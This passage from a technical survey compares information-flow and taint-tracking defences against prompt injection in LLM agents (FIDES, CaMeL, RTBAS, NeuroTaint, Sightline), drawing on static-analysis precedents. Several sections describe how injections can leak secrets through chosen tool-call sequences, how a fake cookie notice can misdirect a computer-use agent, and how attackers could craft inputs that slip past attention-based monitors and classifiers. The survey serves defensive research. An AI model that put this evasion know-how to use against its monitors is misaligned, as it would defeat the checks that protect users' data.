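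However, most of the remaining gap came from the model's mistakes rather than blocked calls. Even without checks, FIDES completed 24 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic loop, because GPT-4o confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. Turning on the checks lowered completion by a further 11 points. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, the 24-point gap shrank to about 6. With checks on for both systems, FIDES beat the basic loop by 16 points using o1, compared with 8 using GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, so the loss may well be smaller with later ones.

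Some of the blocked tasks were ones the policy was meant to block. Several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is hard to distinguish from a prompt injection. In other cases, the planner caused an avoidable block. One Slack request named the channel to use, but the planner listed all the channels anyway, which made the conversation untrusted.

With the checks on, no injection broke the policies in either FIDES or the basic loop, but FIDES completed more tasks at the same level of security. With the checks off, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, one more than against Tool Filter, because nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and continuing. In counting successful attacks, Costa and colleagues excluded injections that only altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. A user who relied on a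 falsified summary might count those too.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also keeps untrusted data away from the planner but gives the planner less freedom. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a paper that extends it, describe how it works. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the entire plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program, calling tools and a quarantined model where the plan says so. One of their examples comes to this:

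```
messages := read_channel("general")
address  := ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Someone who posts in the channel can't add a step to this program, because the planner finished writing it before any messages were read. They could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, so CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, that tool's policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call. A policy that required the recipient to come from a trusted source would block this message, whether or not the address was Bob's.

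FIDES chooses one call at a time and can open a variable if it has to, though this results in a more restrictive label. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. The planner can include branches, but it has to write them all in advance and can't rewrite the plan after an unexpected result. The policies also differ. Girrens and Wang (2026) observe in *SPA* that CaMeL's policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels can't, but that its guarantee then depends on someone having written each policy correctly.

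One advantage of a fixed plan is that conventional analysis works on it. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a model with finitely many states and, before any tool runs, check it against rules such as "never isolate a computer from the network before confirming the alert". They over-approximate loops, so the check can reject a safe plan. When a check fails, the system sends the planner a description of the path that failed and requests a corrected plan.

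### Whether the Astrée precedent carries over

FIDES and CaMeL both still assume that a model's output depends on everything the model reads, and they save work by giving it less to read. Neither does for language models what the ellipse did for digital filters. The closer parallel is between CaMeL's restricted Python and the restricted C of the Airbus programs. In both cases, the analysis is precise because the program is simple.

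The Airbus programs were simple in many ways. Each ran a single endless loop that read sensors, computed outputs and waited for the next clock tick. They used no dynamic memory allocation or unbounded recursion. Tools had generated most of the code from engineers' diagrams, so the same patterns recurred and one improvement could remove hundreds of alarms. Blanchet and colleagues cite a theorem that, for any finite class of programs, some abstract domain gives full precision, but people still have to know the class and then find that domain.

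Even programs slightly outside this class caused difficulties. Delmas and Souyris tried Astrée on another avionics program, which mainly reformatted data, and could not remove one false alarm until the developers modified the tool. They warn that any change to an analysed program can make the analyser too imprecise again, so a customer needs continuing support from the supplier. *INS*, a page from the French national research agency (ANR), describes the analysis of asynchronous avionics software as "much harder", and the researchers built a separate analyser for it.

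A general-purpose agent faces a new task with every request, so nobody can spend months tuning the analysis to each one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. On AgentDojo, CaMeL's plans averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. For computer use, the planner needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, because it had to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and windows that might already be open. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models.

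Attackers also had more ways to misdirect the agent. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could trigger the branch that the planner had written for real cookie notices and send the agent to a malicious website. CaMeL's policies do little to prevent this, because a click at a screen position has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

Defenders of the guarantee can reply that much office work is more predictable than this. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by hand:

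| Tasks | Data-independent, no model needs to read untrusted text | Data-independent with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

The four sets contain 40, 20, 16 and 21 tasks, so 77 of the 97 tasks are data-independent. Kolluri and colleagues found that all the tasks in WASP, another prompt injection benchmark, are data-independent too. A planner that made no mistakes could complete these tasks without reading untrusted text. This suggests that the office assistant may be more like the flight computer than it first appears.

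The reply is good if the guarantee concerns only which tools the agent calls, but weaker if it also covers what the agent passes to them. Costa and colleagues expect an ideal FIDES to complete every data-independent task, but they assume policies that don't check tool arguments. Girrens and Wang built an agent that fixes its whole plan in advance, as CaMeL does, and also checks whether each argument is trusted enough for the tool that receives it. No AgentDojo attack succeeded against it. Without attacks, its completion rate fell from 53.0% to 29.0% when they turned the checks on, mainly because legitimate tasks passed untrusted data to consequential actions. For example, an agent paying a bill that arrived by email can make the same sequence of calls whatever the bill contains, but it takes the account number from an untrusted email.

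AgentDojo's requests also spell out what the user wants, which makes it easier to plan ahead. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the ability to act on new information among the main benefits of agents, and gives the example of an agent that learns to use an unfamiliar programming interface from a web page. A programming agent that runs a test, reads the error message and decides what to fix does data-dependent work at nearly every step. An organisation could still specialise, as Airbus did, by giving an agent one narrow job, a few tools and policies tuned to both. The AgentDojo experiments don't show how well that would work, because Costa and colleagues used the same generic policies for all four sets of tasks.

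## The case for accepting missed flows in exchange for fewer false alarms

Many people who build analysis tools deliberately let them miss some problems to reduce false alarms. They argue that an incomplete tool that people use prevents more harm than a complete one that people ignore.

The argument comes down to a multiplication. If a tool reports a share d of the real problems, and people act on a share a of those reports, the share of problems they fix is

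d × a.

A sound tool reports every real problem, so d, the fraction of real problems it finds, is 1. If false alarms have taught people to dismiss most of its reports, and they act on only a fifth of the real ones, they fix 20% of the problems. If another tool finds only 70% of the problems but people act on 80% of those reports, they fix 56%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that d stays the same over time. That is reasonable for accidental bugs, but an attacker who learns what a tool misses can lower d.

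### Soundiness

Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, gave a name to what most tool builders were already doing. They call an analysis "soundy" if it over-approximates most of a programming language but deliberately ignores a few features that are too hard to handle. One such feature is JavaScript's `eval`:

```
code := read(settings_file)
eval(code)
public := x
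```

The text in the file could copy the secret into `x` or any other variable it can reach. A sound tool has to assume that it copies the secret into all of them, so it soon reports leaks all over the program. A soundy tool treats `eval` as doing nothing unless it can work out the text in advance, so it reports nothing here and misses the leak if there is one.

Livshits and colleagues list features that analyses commonly skip:

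| Language | Skipped features | What the analysis can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C and C++ | Jumps that bypass normal function returns, pointer arithmetic, pointers made from numbers | Changes to arbitrary parts of memory |
| Java and C# | Reflection (choosing code by name at run time), calls to code in other languages | Much of the program, and side effects of the outside code |
| JavaScript | `eval`, code loaded while running, data passed through the web page | Code that runs, and flows of data |

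Language features such as `eval` and reflection are common. Few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` completely, and an analysis of the Eclipse programming environment that ignored reflection would probably omit most of the program. Livshits and colleagues knew of no sound whole-program analyser that worked on industrial programs in a mainstream language. Astrée is close to a counterexample, but the Airbus programs it analysed were written in a restricted style of C that avoided many of the difficulties.

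They ask researchers to state which features an analysis skips and to measure how much that matters for the programs they test. In 2015 there was little data on this. When they polled experts, nobody could name a reliable survey of how often C and C++ programs use dangerous features such as pointer arithmetic. A tool's builders could therefore know exactly which features it skipped and still have little idea how many bugs it missed as a result.

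Livshits and colleagues include security analyses among the uses where gaps are acceptable. This is plausible when a company checks its own programmers' code for mistakes, but harder to defend when the code's author may be hostile, because that author can use a list of skipped features to decide where to hide a leak.

### RacerD

RacerD, a tool that Facebook built for its Android apps, checks Java programs for data races. A data race occurs when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same memory without coordinating, and at least one writes to it. If two threads run `count := count + 1` when the count is 5, each may read 5 and write 6, so one of the increments is lost.

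*RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) describes a project that began in early 2016 as an attempt to prove programs free of races. The team expected a first version to take about two years. Later that year, engineers who were about to make part of Facebook's News Feed multi-threaded asked for help. They needed to get reports within 15 minutes of a code change, the reports had to be ones developers would act on, and they couldn't annotate thousands of lines of code first. The team therefore stopped working towards a proof and built a bug finder.

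RacerD summarises each method of a class separately, recording which fields the method reads or writes, whether it holds a lock, and which thread it runs on. It then compares the summaries in pairs. It reports a race if two methods use the same field, at least one writes to it, and neither a lock nor a shared thread prevents them from using it at the same time.

RacerD decides whether two methods use the same field by comparing the text of the code. It matches `a.count` with `a.count` but not with `b.count`, even if `a` and `b` are two names for one object. This misses some races but avoids a general analysis of which names refer to the same object, which is slow and often imprecise.

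Facebook's developers resolved more than 2,500 of RacerD's reports, some by fixing a race and others by adding a note about which threads would run the code. Blackshear and colleagues used fix rates to estimate that about 20% of reports were false alarms. Developers fixed 50% of RacerD's reports within the same code change, compared with 70% for another Facebook checker that in theory raises no false alarms. Developers therefore seem to leave about 30% of reports unfixed for other reasons, and the estimate treats the remaining 20% as false alarms. It is a rough estimate, and even hours of inspection sometimes did not settle whether a report was correct.

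RacerD's developers knew of only three races that had reached production undetected by the tool during the News Feed work. Programming errors in RacerD caused all three misses. The developers acknowledge that other races may have gone unnoticed.

They also compared RacerD with Chord, a 2006 tool that aims to be sound apart from a few language features. On eight programs, Chord raised 5,695 alarms and RacerD raised 838, although Chord's total includes duplicates. They checked two of the programs by hand. In one, a tool for downloading websites, 6 of Chord's 30 alarms were real. All 9 of RacerD's alarms were real, and they included 3 races that Chord had missed despite aiming for soundness.

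*A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) describes two later attempts by the team to close some of RacerD's gaps. One colleague added an analysis of objects that escape the method that created them, and another added a simple analysis of different names for the same object. Both raised too many false alarms to go into production.

Gorogiannis and colleagues then asked whether a tool that is not sound could still have a theorem behind it. Let P be a program without recursion, and let P* be the same program with every condition replaced by a free choice, so that any branch can run at any time. Every race in P is also a race in P*. They proved that a modified version of RacerD satisfies

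reports ⊆ races(P*).

Every report is therefore a real race in P*, the version of P that can take any branch. It is a false alarm for P only if the race needs a combination of branches that P never takes. This is rare in most of Facebook's product code, which seldom decides whether to take a lock by testing a value that can change. The theorem does not limit how many races the tool misses. The original tool does not satisfy the theorem, and the modified version made 10–57% fewer reports.

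RacerD is good evidence for the view where the errors are accidental, since nobody at Facebook was writing races designed to get past it.

### What taint trackers leave out

Most taint trackers make a similar choice by ignoring implicit flows. This program shows what they can miss:

```
if secret > guess then print("greater")
else print("smaller")
```

The program prints only fixed words, so a tracker that follows copied data reports nothing. But someone who chooses the guesses can halve the remaining range each time and find a 32-bit secret in 32 tries.

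King, Hicks and colleagues (2008), in *Implicit Flows*, measured the drawbacks of tracking implicit flows. They took six functions from Java security libraries, three for logging in to a server and three for cryptographic operations. They labelled passwords, keys and similar data as secret and all outputs as public. They then ran a checker that follows both explicit and implicit flows, and inspected every alarm by hand.

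| Type of flow | Alarms | True leaks | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit | 870 | 145 | 725 |

If the checker had ignored implicit flows, it would have raised no false alarms, but it would have missed 145 of the 162 true leaks. King and colleagues did not rate the severity of these leaks, but they describe most of the true implicit flows as technical violations, such as the length of an encrypted message revealing the length of the original. Other implicit flows are dangerous. For example, a system that reveals the stage at which decryption failed can end up leaking its private key.

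Nearly all the false alarms came from possible run-time errors. If a program branches on a secret and then crashes inside that branch, an observer can tell which way the program went. Almost any line of Java can crash in principle, for example by using a missing object or reading past the end of an array. The checker raised an alarm wherever it couldn't rule out such a crash, which produced 757 alarms, 706 of them false.

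A possible compromise is to ignore only those run-time errors. King and colleagues did not test this directly, but by these counts such a checker would have raised 130 alarms, 19 of them false, and still found 111 of the 162 true leaks. They recommended keeping all the alarms but ranking them, with explicit flows first, then ordinary branches, then errors.

Conflux, the system in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-flow Relationships* (2021), also follows some implicit flows and drops others. It works on running programs. The standard rule for such programs puts a branch's label on everything the program writes until the two paths rejoin. In loops, this quickly gets out of hand. The following code decodes web addresses, in which `%40` stands for `@`:

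```
while i < length(input)
    if input[i] = "%" then
        output[n] := decode(input[i+1], input[i+2])
        i := i + 2
    else output[n] := input[i]
    i := i + 1
    n := n + 1
```

The percent sign affects how far `i` moves, so `i` picks up the percent sign's label. Every later character then picks up that label too, because the program uses `i` to find the character. After a few percent signs, each new character carries the labels of all the earlier ones.

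Conflux narrows the rule in three ways:

- It follows a branch only if the branch depends on an equality, such as `input[i] = "%"`, and ignores comparisons such as `x > 5`.
- It labels only statements that the program can't reach without taking that branch.
- In a loop, it ignores the link between a condition and an assignment if the condition changes from one pass to the next but the assignment stays the same.

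The last rule solves the problem with `i`. A percent sign anywhere in the input could trigger `i := i + 2`, so that step gives little information about any particular percent sign. The assignment to `output[n]` writes to a new place each time, so Conflux keeps the link between that assignment and the percent sign.

The benchmark had 48 tests of text encoders and decoders from eight Java libraries. Each input character had its own label. Because these programs only change how text is written, the correct labels for the output were known in advance. Conflux had the highest F1 score, which counts false alarms and misses equally, on 43 tests, including ties. It had false alarms in 2 tests, compared with 45 for the standard rule. It missed flows mainly where an encoder checked whether a character fell within a range, because a range check is not an equality check.

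A hostile programmer could easily exploit the same gap by replacing an equality check with a pair of range checks, which would make Conflux miss the flow. The paper therefore excludes malicious programs and presents Conflux as an aid for tasks such as debugging.

Lookup tables raise the same issue without any branch:

```
letter := keyboard_table[keystroke]
```

When a program looks up a key press in a public table to find the matching letter, a tracker that follows only copied data leaves the letter unlabelled, even though it reveals which key the user pressed. Pointer tainting fixes this by labelling whatever a program fetches from an address that depends on labelled data. The labels can then spread to much harmless data, because programs constantly calculate addresses from other values. Slowinska and Bos criticised pointer tainting for serious, built-in false alarms and misses. *Tainting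 is not pointless* (2010) replied that many of their arguments apply when pointer tainting is used to analyse malware, but not when it is used to stop attacks that corrupt a program's memory. Because the two uses have different aims, the same tracking rule can produce too many false alarms for one and be acceptable for the other.

### Explicit secrecy in FIDES

Systems that offer a guarantee sometimes make this concession too. FIDES, for instance, guarantees explicit secrecy rather than noninterference.

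To define it, take one run of the agent and let g be the effect of that run's tool calls on the stored data. Let d₁ be the data at the start of the run, and let d₂ be any other data with the same public part. Explicit secrecy requires that

d₁ ₌ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) ₌ₗ g(d₂).

The definition requires the public results to stay the same if the secrets change but the agent makes the same calls. Unlike noninterference, it doesn't account for whether different secrets would have led the agent to make different calls, because it uses the same g on both sides.

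Suppose an agent has read a confidential four-digit code. It has ten tools that take no arguments, and each refreshes a different public web page, numbered 0 to 9. If the agent refreshes pages 4, 0, 7 and 1 in that order, anyone who can see the update times learns the code. Explicit secrecy still holds, because refreshing page 4 has the same effect whatever the code is, and the secrecy policy allows every call.

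An agent that makes n calls, each a choice among k such tools, can produce kⁿ different sequences and so leak up to n log₂ k bits. In the example this is about 13 bits, enough for any four-digit code. An attacker could use a prompt injection to request exactly this sequence. The trust policy would stop it only if the operator had classed refreshing a page as a consequential action.

Costa and colleagues also leave out timing and the size of network messages. They defend explicit secrecy as a practical compromise and point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, have adopted it too. Explicit secrecy still stops the agent from copying a secret into an email, which is the easier way to steal it.

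### Trained resistance and action classifiers

For AI agents, this view relies on defences that assess what an agent reads or does. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions that arrive in tool results. They can also add a classifier, which may be a second language model, to check each proposed tool call and allow it, block it or send it to a person for review.

In the office example, label checks blocked a message telling C that Monday's meeting was at 3 pm. A classifier could avoid this false alarm by comparing the message with A's request, finding that A had asked for it, and letting it through. But it would also let the message through, and miss the leak, if a web page had made the agent write "3 pm" as a signal about B's leave.

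Fewer false alarms also reduce the approval load, the number of times a person must approve something for the agent's tasks to finish. Suppose a task takes 20 harmless tool calls. A rule that sends half of them for review requires 10 approvals per task, while a classifier with a 2% false-alarm rate requires an average of 0.4. Costa and colleagues warn that repeated requests can wear users down and that attackers can manipulate the person who approves. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful calls and an attentive user rejects 80% of those it flags, together they stop 72% of harmful calls. The stricter rule stops fewer if its users reject less than 72% of the harmful calls they see.

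The 10% miss rate is the least reliable number in this calculation, because a measured miss rate covers only the attacks that someone tried. The main objection to trained resistance and classifiers is that attackers who adapt to them eventually get through.

One reply is that systems with a guarantee also have gaps that persistent attackers can look for, such as the choice of tools in FIDES. This is only partly convincing, because the gap in explicit secrecy is known in advance and an operator can close much of it by restricting the tools, whereas a classifier's gaps may be unknown. A stronger reply is that an operator could combine the methods, using strict label checks for payments and deletions and a classifier for everything else. An attacker who fooled the classifier could then do only limited damage.

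Classifiers can also catch some harm that label checks are not designed to catch. Costa and colleagues note that models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted. If a user asks an agent to delete an old draft and it picks the final version, every label is correct and the trust policy allows the deletion. A classifier that compares the call with the request might detect the mistake. Such mistakes resemble the accidental bugs that RacerD was built to find, because no attacker is adapting to the defence.

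## The case for estimating which inputs a language model used

In the office example, label checks blocked a message about Monday's meeting because the agent had opened a personnel file and a web page, although the message used neither. Some researchers would keep the labels and policies and change only the step that caused this false alarm, the model call. They argue that tracking loses most of its precision there, so a system should estimate which inputs the model used for each output and drop the labels of the others.

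The conservative merge treats every model call alike, but how much of an input reaches the output depends greatly on the prompt. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng et al., 2026) classified 9,083 inputs to model calls in open-source Python programs by how each was reflected in the output. A request to translate a text keeps nearly all of it, a request to rate it from 1 to 5 reduces it to one digit, and some inputs leave no visible trace. In the Sightline study, 12–14% of inputs went unused.

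The proposals differ most in what happens when the estimate is wrong. Some systems remove inputs estimated to be irrelevant before the model writes its output. A mistake can then make the output worse, but its label is still correct. Others estimate which inputs influenced an output after the model has written it, so a mistake can remove the label from secret information. All of the proposals measure influence, and whether that is the right thing to measure is a separate dispute.

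### Answering again without the dropped inputs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, test whether the model could have given much the same answer without the restricted documents. In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted page that says about 8.4 million and an untrusted page that says around 8 million. The system then does the following:

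1. The model answers from both pages: "approximately 8.4 million". The conservative merge would label this answer untrusted.
2. The system removes the untrusted page and checks how probable the same answer now is.
3. If the answer is still about as probable, the model answers again from the trusted page alone.
4. The system discards the first answer and returns the second one, with a trusted label.

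The check in step 2 uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the n tokens of an answer the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

The answer's perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token and 2 if it gives each token a probability of one half. The answer passes if removing the documents raises its perplexity by no more than a tolerance λ.

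If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, the system only has to test removing all the untrusted documents together, even though fourteen documents have 16,384 subsets. The search requires many more tests when many documents have labels that don't rank above or below one another.

The second answer's trusted label is correct even if the estimate was wrong or the untrusted page contained a prompt injection, because the model wrote that answer without the page. An attacker can still make the system less useful by filling an untrusted page with distracting text. If the trusted pages then no longer support the first answer, the restrictive label stays.

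Siddiqui and colleagues wrote 20 agent conversations in which the untrusted search result was redundant or irrelevant. Their method found the trusted label in 17 of them with a small version of Llama 2, a 2023 language model, and in 19 with a large version. The headline figure of 85% comes from these 20 conversations. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 conversations with the small version and 16 with the large one.

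A larger test used pairs of news articles, one trusted and one untrusted. The trusted label was achievable for 647 questions, and the method found it for 57% of them with the small model and 39% with the large one. When the method relaxed a label, it was wrong about a fifth of the time, and a system that kept the first answer would have mislabelled those cases. The results also depended heavily on λ, and the best value differed between tests, so an operator might have to tune it for each kind of task.

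### RTBAS: hiding irrelevant history at each step

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, bring withholding into the agent loop. Before each step, a screener picks out the parts of the history that matter for what the agent does next:

```
relevant := screener(history)
label    := merged label of everything in relevant
visible  := parts of history that label permits
reply    := model(visible)
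if policy forbids (reply, label) then ask the user
```

In the office example, the screener should find that the message to C needs only A's request. RTBAS then hides the personnel file and the web page from the model, and the message goes out with a trusted label that lets C read it. Hiding both also prevents the web page from making the agent write "3 pm" as a signal about B's leave.

If the screener wrongly marks the web page as relevant, the model sees the page, but the label becomes untrusted and the user has to approve the message. If the screener leaves out something the task needs, the model may fail at the task. Zhong and colleagues conclude that screening mistakes can reduce usefulness but can't compromise security.

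They built two screeners. One is a second language model that receives the history with each part marked and lists the parts that matter. The other uses attention, the weights a model gives to earlier text as it writes. Companies that sell commercial models don't reveal these weights, so a small open model processes the history together with a draft of the agent's reply. A small neural network then predicts which parts of the history the draft depends on. It was right 81% of the time on test data, which would be far too low if security depended on it.

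On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policies. It did not track one other injection because the text containing it was already labelled as trusted. Compared with no defence, task completion without attacks fell by 10% with the model judge and by 7.4% with the attention screener. Under attack, the losses were less than 1% and 3%. The tests skipped every forbidden call, so task completion would have been higher if a user could have approved some of them. The attention screener was trained on data from 40 AgentDojo cases, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work.

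The average does not show the large loss on the Slack tasks, where completion fell to 22% with the model judge and 33% with the attention screener. Many of those tasks require the agent to read an untrusted web page and act on its contents. Because the page influences the action, even a perfect screener would keep the page's label.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a stored credit card. Requesting approval before every tool call interrupted the user unnecessarily in 11 of them. The model judge reduced this to 3 tasks and the attention screener to 6. Each screener also failed to request approval in 4 tasks that needed it. Because RTBAS hides whatever the screener leaves out, such a failure tends to leave the agent without data it needs rather than leak that data.

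Screening roughly doubled both cost and running time. On the banking tasks, the average cost rose from about 1.5 cents to 2.8 cents with the attention screener and 3.2 cents with the judge, and the time rose from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 and 9.7 seconds. Zhong and colleagues estimate that Siddiqui and colleagues' search would need 16 to 64 extra model calls with four to six security levels. That estimate seems too high for ranked levels, where the search needs at most one check per level, but it is plausible for categories that combine freely.

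### NeuroTaint: reconstructing influence from a log

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint as an auditing tool. It works on the log of a finished run, so it can't stop the agent from sending an email during that run. It first builds a graph that connects each source, such as a web page, to the later tool calls it could have reached. The graph carries over between sessions, so NeuroTaint can connect a note the agent saves on Monday to its use on Thursday.

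For each consequential action, it then looks for the source's content in the call, starting with the cheapest test:

1. It searches for a unique marker that it attached to the source text when the agent read it.
2. It measures how much of the wording the two texts share in the same order.
3. It compares their meanings, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers.
4. It repeats the comparison with short pieces of the source, in case a long page contains one harmful paragraph.

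Even if none of these finds a match, the source may still have influenced which action the agent chose. NeuroTaint replaces the source in the log with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an influence. This answer is a prediction, since NeuroTaint does not rerun the agent.

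Cai and colleagues also built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source influences the action.

| | False alarms (of 200 scenarios without influence) | Misses (of 200 scenarios with influence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeuroTaint | 16 | 13 |
| FIDES | 106 | 92 |

The comparison is less favourable to NeuroTaint than it looks. FIDES is a system for blocking calls, but the test used it as a detector that reports a flow when it finds a known path from a source to an action. A conservative merge that covered every tool and all stored memory would miss no flows, however many false alarms it raised. The FIDES detector reported no flows on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. On InjecAgent, an existing set of injection attacks, the two tools scored almost the same.

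NeuroTaint's errors show where this kind of matching is weak. Ten of its 13 misses involved text that the agent had repeatedly reworded or had stored and used later. In the other three, the source changed which action the agent chose but left almost no trace in the action's arguments. Most of its false alarms came from outputs that covered the same topic as the source, or that the model could have written from general knowledge.

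A second model can review the reports. Claude Opus 4.6 cleared all 16 false alarms but also dismissed about 8 real flows, so misses rose from 13 to about 21. That may be a good trade-off for someone investigating an incident, but using the review to decide which labels to remove would be risky.

### Sightline: reading attention with a calibrated miss rate

Sightline is the only one of these methods that attaches a target rate to its misses. For each output token, each of a model's attention heads gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Qwen3-8B, the main model in the experiments, has 1,152 such heads. Let aₜᵢ be the weight that one head gives to position i when the model is producing the output at position t. Xu and colleagues define that head's reading mass for an input occupying the positions S as

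mₜ(S) = Σ aₜᵢ, summed over all i in S.

If an input has three tokens with weights of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, its reading mass is 0.35.

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. Xu and colleagues use this to prove that an input with no attention route to the output can't affect it through small changes. In practice every input gets a little attention, and a model can attend to an input without using it, so Sightline has to learn the difference from examples:

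1. It runs an open model once over the recorded prompt and output and collects the average and peak reading mass for every head, along with the input's share of the attention that the head gives to the prompt.
2. A logistic regression turns these numbers (3,456 of them for Qwen3-8B) into one score per input. Its training data are calls that three language models had labelled by majority vote.
3. Sightline drops the labels of inputs whose score is below a threshold.

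This estimate takes 0.12–0.20 seconds per call. If the model that produced the output is closed, an open model can process the same text instead, with about the same accuracy.

#### Why gradients fail on confident outputs

A more obvious approach is to alter an input slightly and measure how the output probabilities change. GIF, a method by Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), does this with the numbers that represent the input inside the model. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction and 27 bits to the employer's hiring criteria. The proof for GIF covers only small changes to the recorded input.

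Small changes reveal little when the model is sure of its answer. Suppose it chooses between "yes" and "no", and z is the lead of "yes" over "no" in the model's raw scores. Then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and d(log p)/dz = 1 − p.

At p = 0.999, the gradient is a thousandth of the effect on the raw scores. If a model assigns a probability of nearly 1 to an email containing a meeting request, the gradient with respect to the email will therefore be close to zero, even though a different email would have produced the opposite answer. Xu and colleagues prove that the same factor of 1 − p limits gradient measures in general, including GIF's.

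Such outputs are common. In one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B gave all other tokens combined less than 1% of the probability. Xu and colleagues measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen used input above an unused one, where guessing gives 50%. On the most confident fifth of outputs, the original GIF scored 49–65%, an adapted version 63–75%, and Sightline 91–96%.

#### Why removal fails on duplicates

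Removing an input and checking whether the output changes avoids this problem, but the test can fail when two inputs contain the same information. Suppose an employee's salary appears in both an email and a spreadsheet, and the agent writes it into a message. Removing either one alone leaves the message unchanged, because the other still has the figure. A tracker that tested them separately would therefore drop both labels from a message that contains the salary.

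In the experiments, adding two extra copies of an input lowered the score for single removal from 93–97% to 54–69%, while Sightline stayed at 99–100%. Duplicates don't cause this problem for the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, which removes all documents above a given label together and has the model answer again. Any figure in the new answer must therefore have come from a permitted source.

#### What the calibration promises

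The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting error rates. Xu and colleagues group programs into families, each made up of a repository and its forks. They draw one input that the model really used from each of n families, sort the scores, and set the threshold at the k-th lowest, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and α is the target miss rate. With 999 families and a target of 1%, k is 10. Now add a used input from a new family. If it resembles the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000.

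The formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping the new family with any of the old ones would not change the probabilities. The guarantee is also an average over programs and calibration sets, so Sightline could miss more than 1% of the flows in a particular program or of a particular kind.

At the 1% target, Sightline removed 43.9–65.6% of the spurious flows across four models, 1.6 to 2.6 times as many as the best competing method. For example, if 130 of 1,000 inputs went unused, Sightline would drop about 57 to 85 of the 130 unneeded labels, along with roughly 9 of the 870 correct ones. With a threshold from a different collection of programs, it still removed 43.8–60.1% of the spurious flows and missed about 1% of the real ones.

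Xu and colleagues also tried Sightline on 120 tool calls by a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo, with a looser target of 5%. It removed half the label creep, and a trust policy like FIDES's still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. They did not measure how many more tasks the agent could finish. The gain could be well below half, because a single remaining label can block a call. If a call has three unneeded labels and Sightline has an independent 50% chance of removing each, it removes all three only one time in eight.

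### An attacker who looks for the missed 1%

The obvious objection to Sightline is that attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Calibration is reliable only if future cases resemble past ones, and the past cases came from ordinary programs whose developers had no reason to hide an input's influence. An attacker with an open model can search for wording that changes the agent's action but scores below the threshold. The miss rate on such inputs could be far above 1%.

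Xu and colleagues construct a theoretical attention head that gives an input a weight of about two billionths, even though changing that input would reverse the output. None of the 11,746 used inputs in their Qwen3-8B data came close to this, since at least 11 heads gave each of them a reading mass of 0.01 or more. This suggests that such cases are unlikely to arise by accident, but the data included no inputs written to avoid attention.

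The AgentDojo result is not conclusive either, because the attacks were not designed to get past Sightline. Even for attacks of the same kind, blocking all 34 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%. The calibration labels also count only influence visible in the output, so a covert signal that the labelling models overlooked would not count as a miss.

Xu and colleagues do not test an attacker who adapts. Their closest defense is to calibrate separately for each level of model confidence, because misses cluster where confidence is highest. This kept the miss rate below 1% in each fifth of the outputs, grouped by confidence, and still removed 42.5–61.0% of the spurious flows. It stops an attacker from exploiting confident outputs as a group, but the attacker can still search for an unusual input within a group. The test on a second collection of programs does not cover such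 an attacker either, because those programs were also ordinary.

RTBAS and the method of Siddiqui and colleagues handle estimation errors better, because their labels don't depend on the estimate being right. An operator could combine the approaches by using Sightline to choose which inputs to withhold and then having the model regenerate its output without them. A missed flow would then reduce the output's quality somewhat instead of leaking a secret. This would require a second model call, and some tasks would fail because the agent no longer had the inputs it needed.

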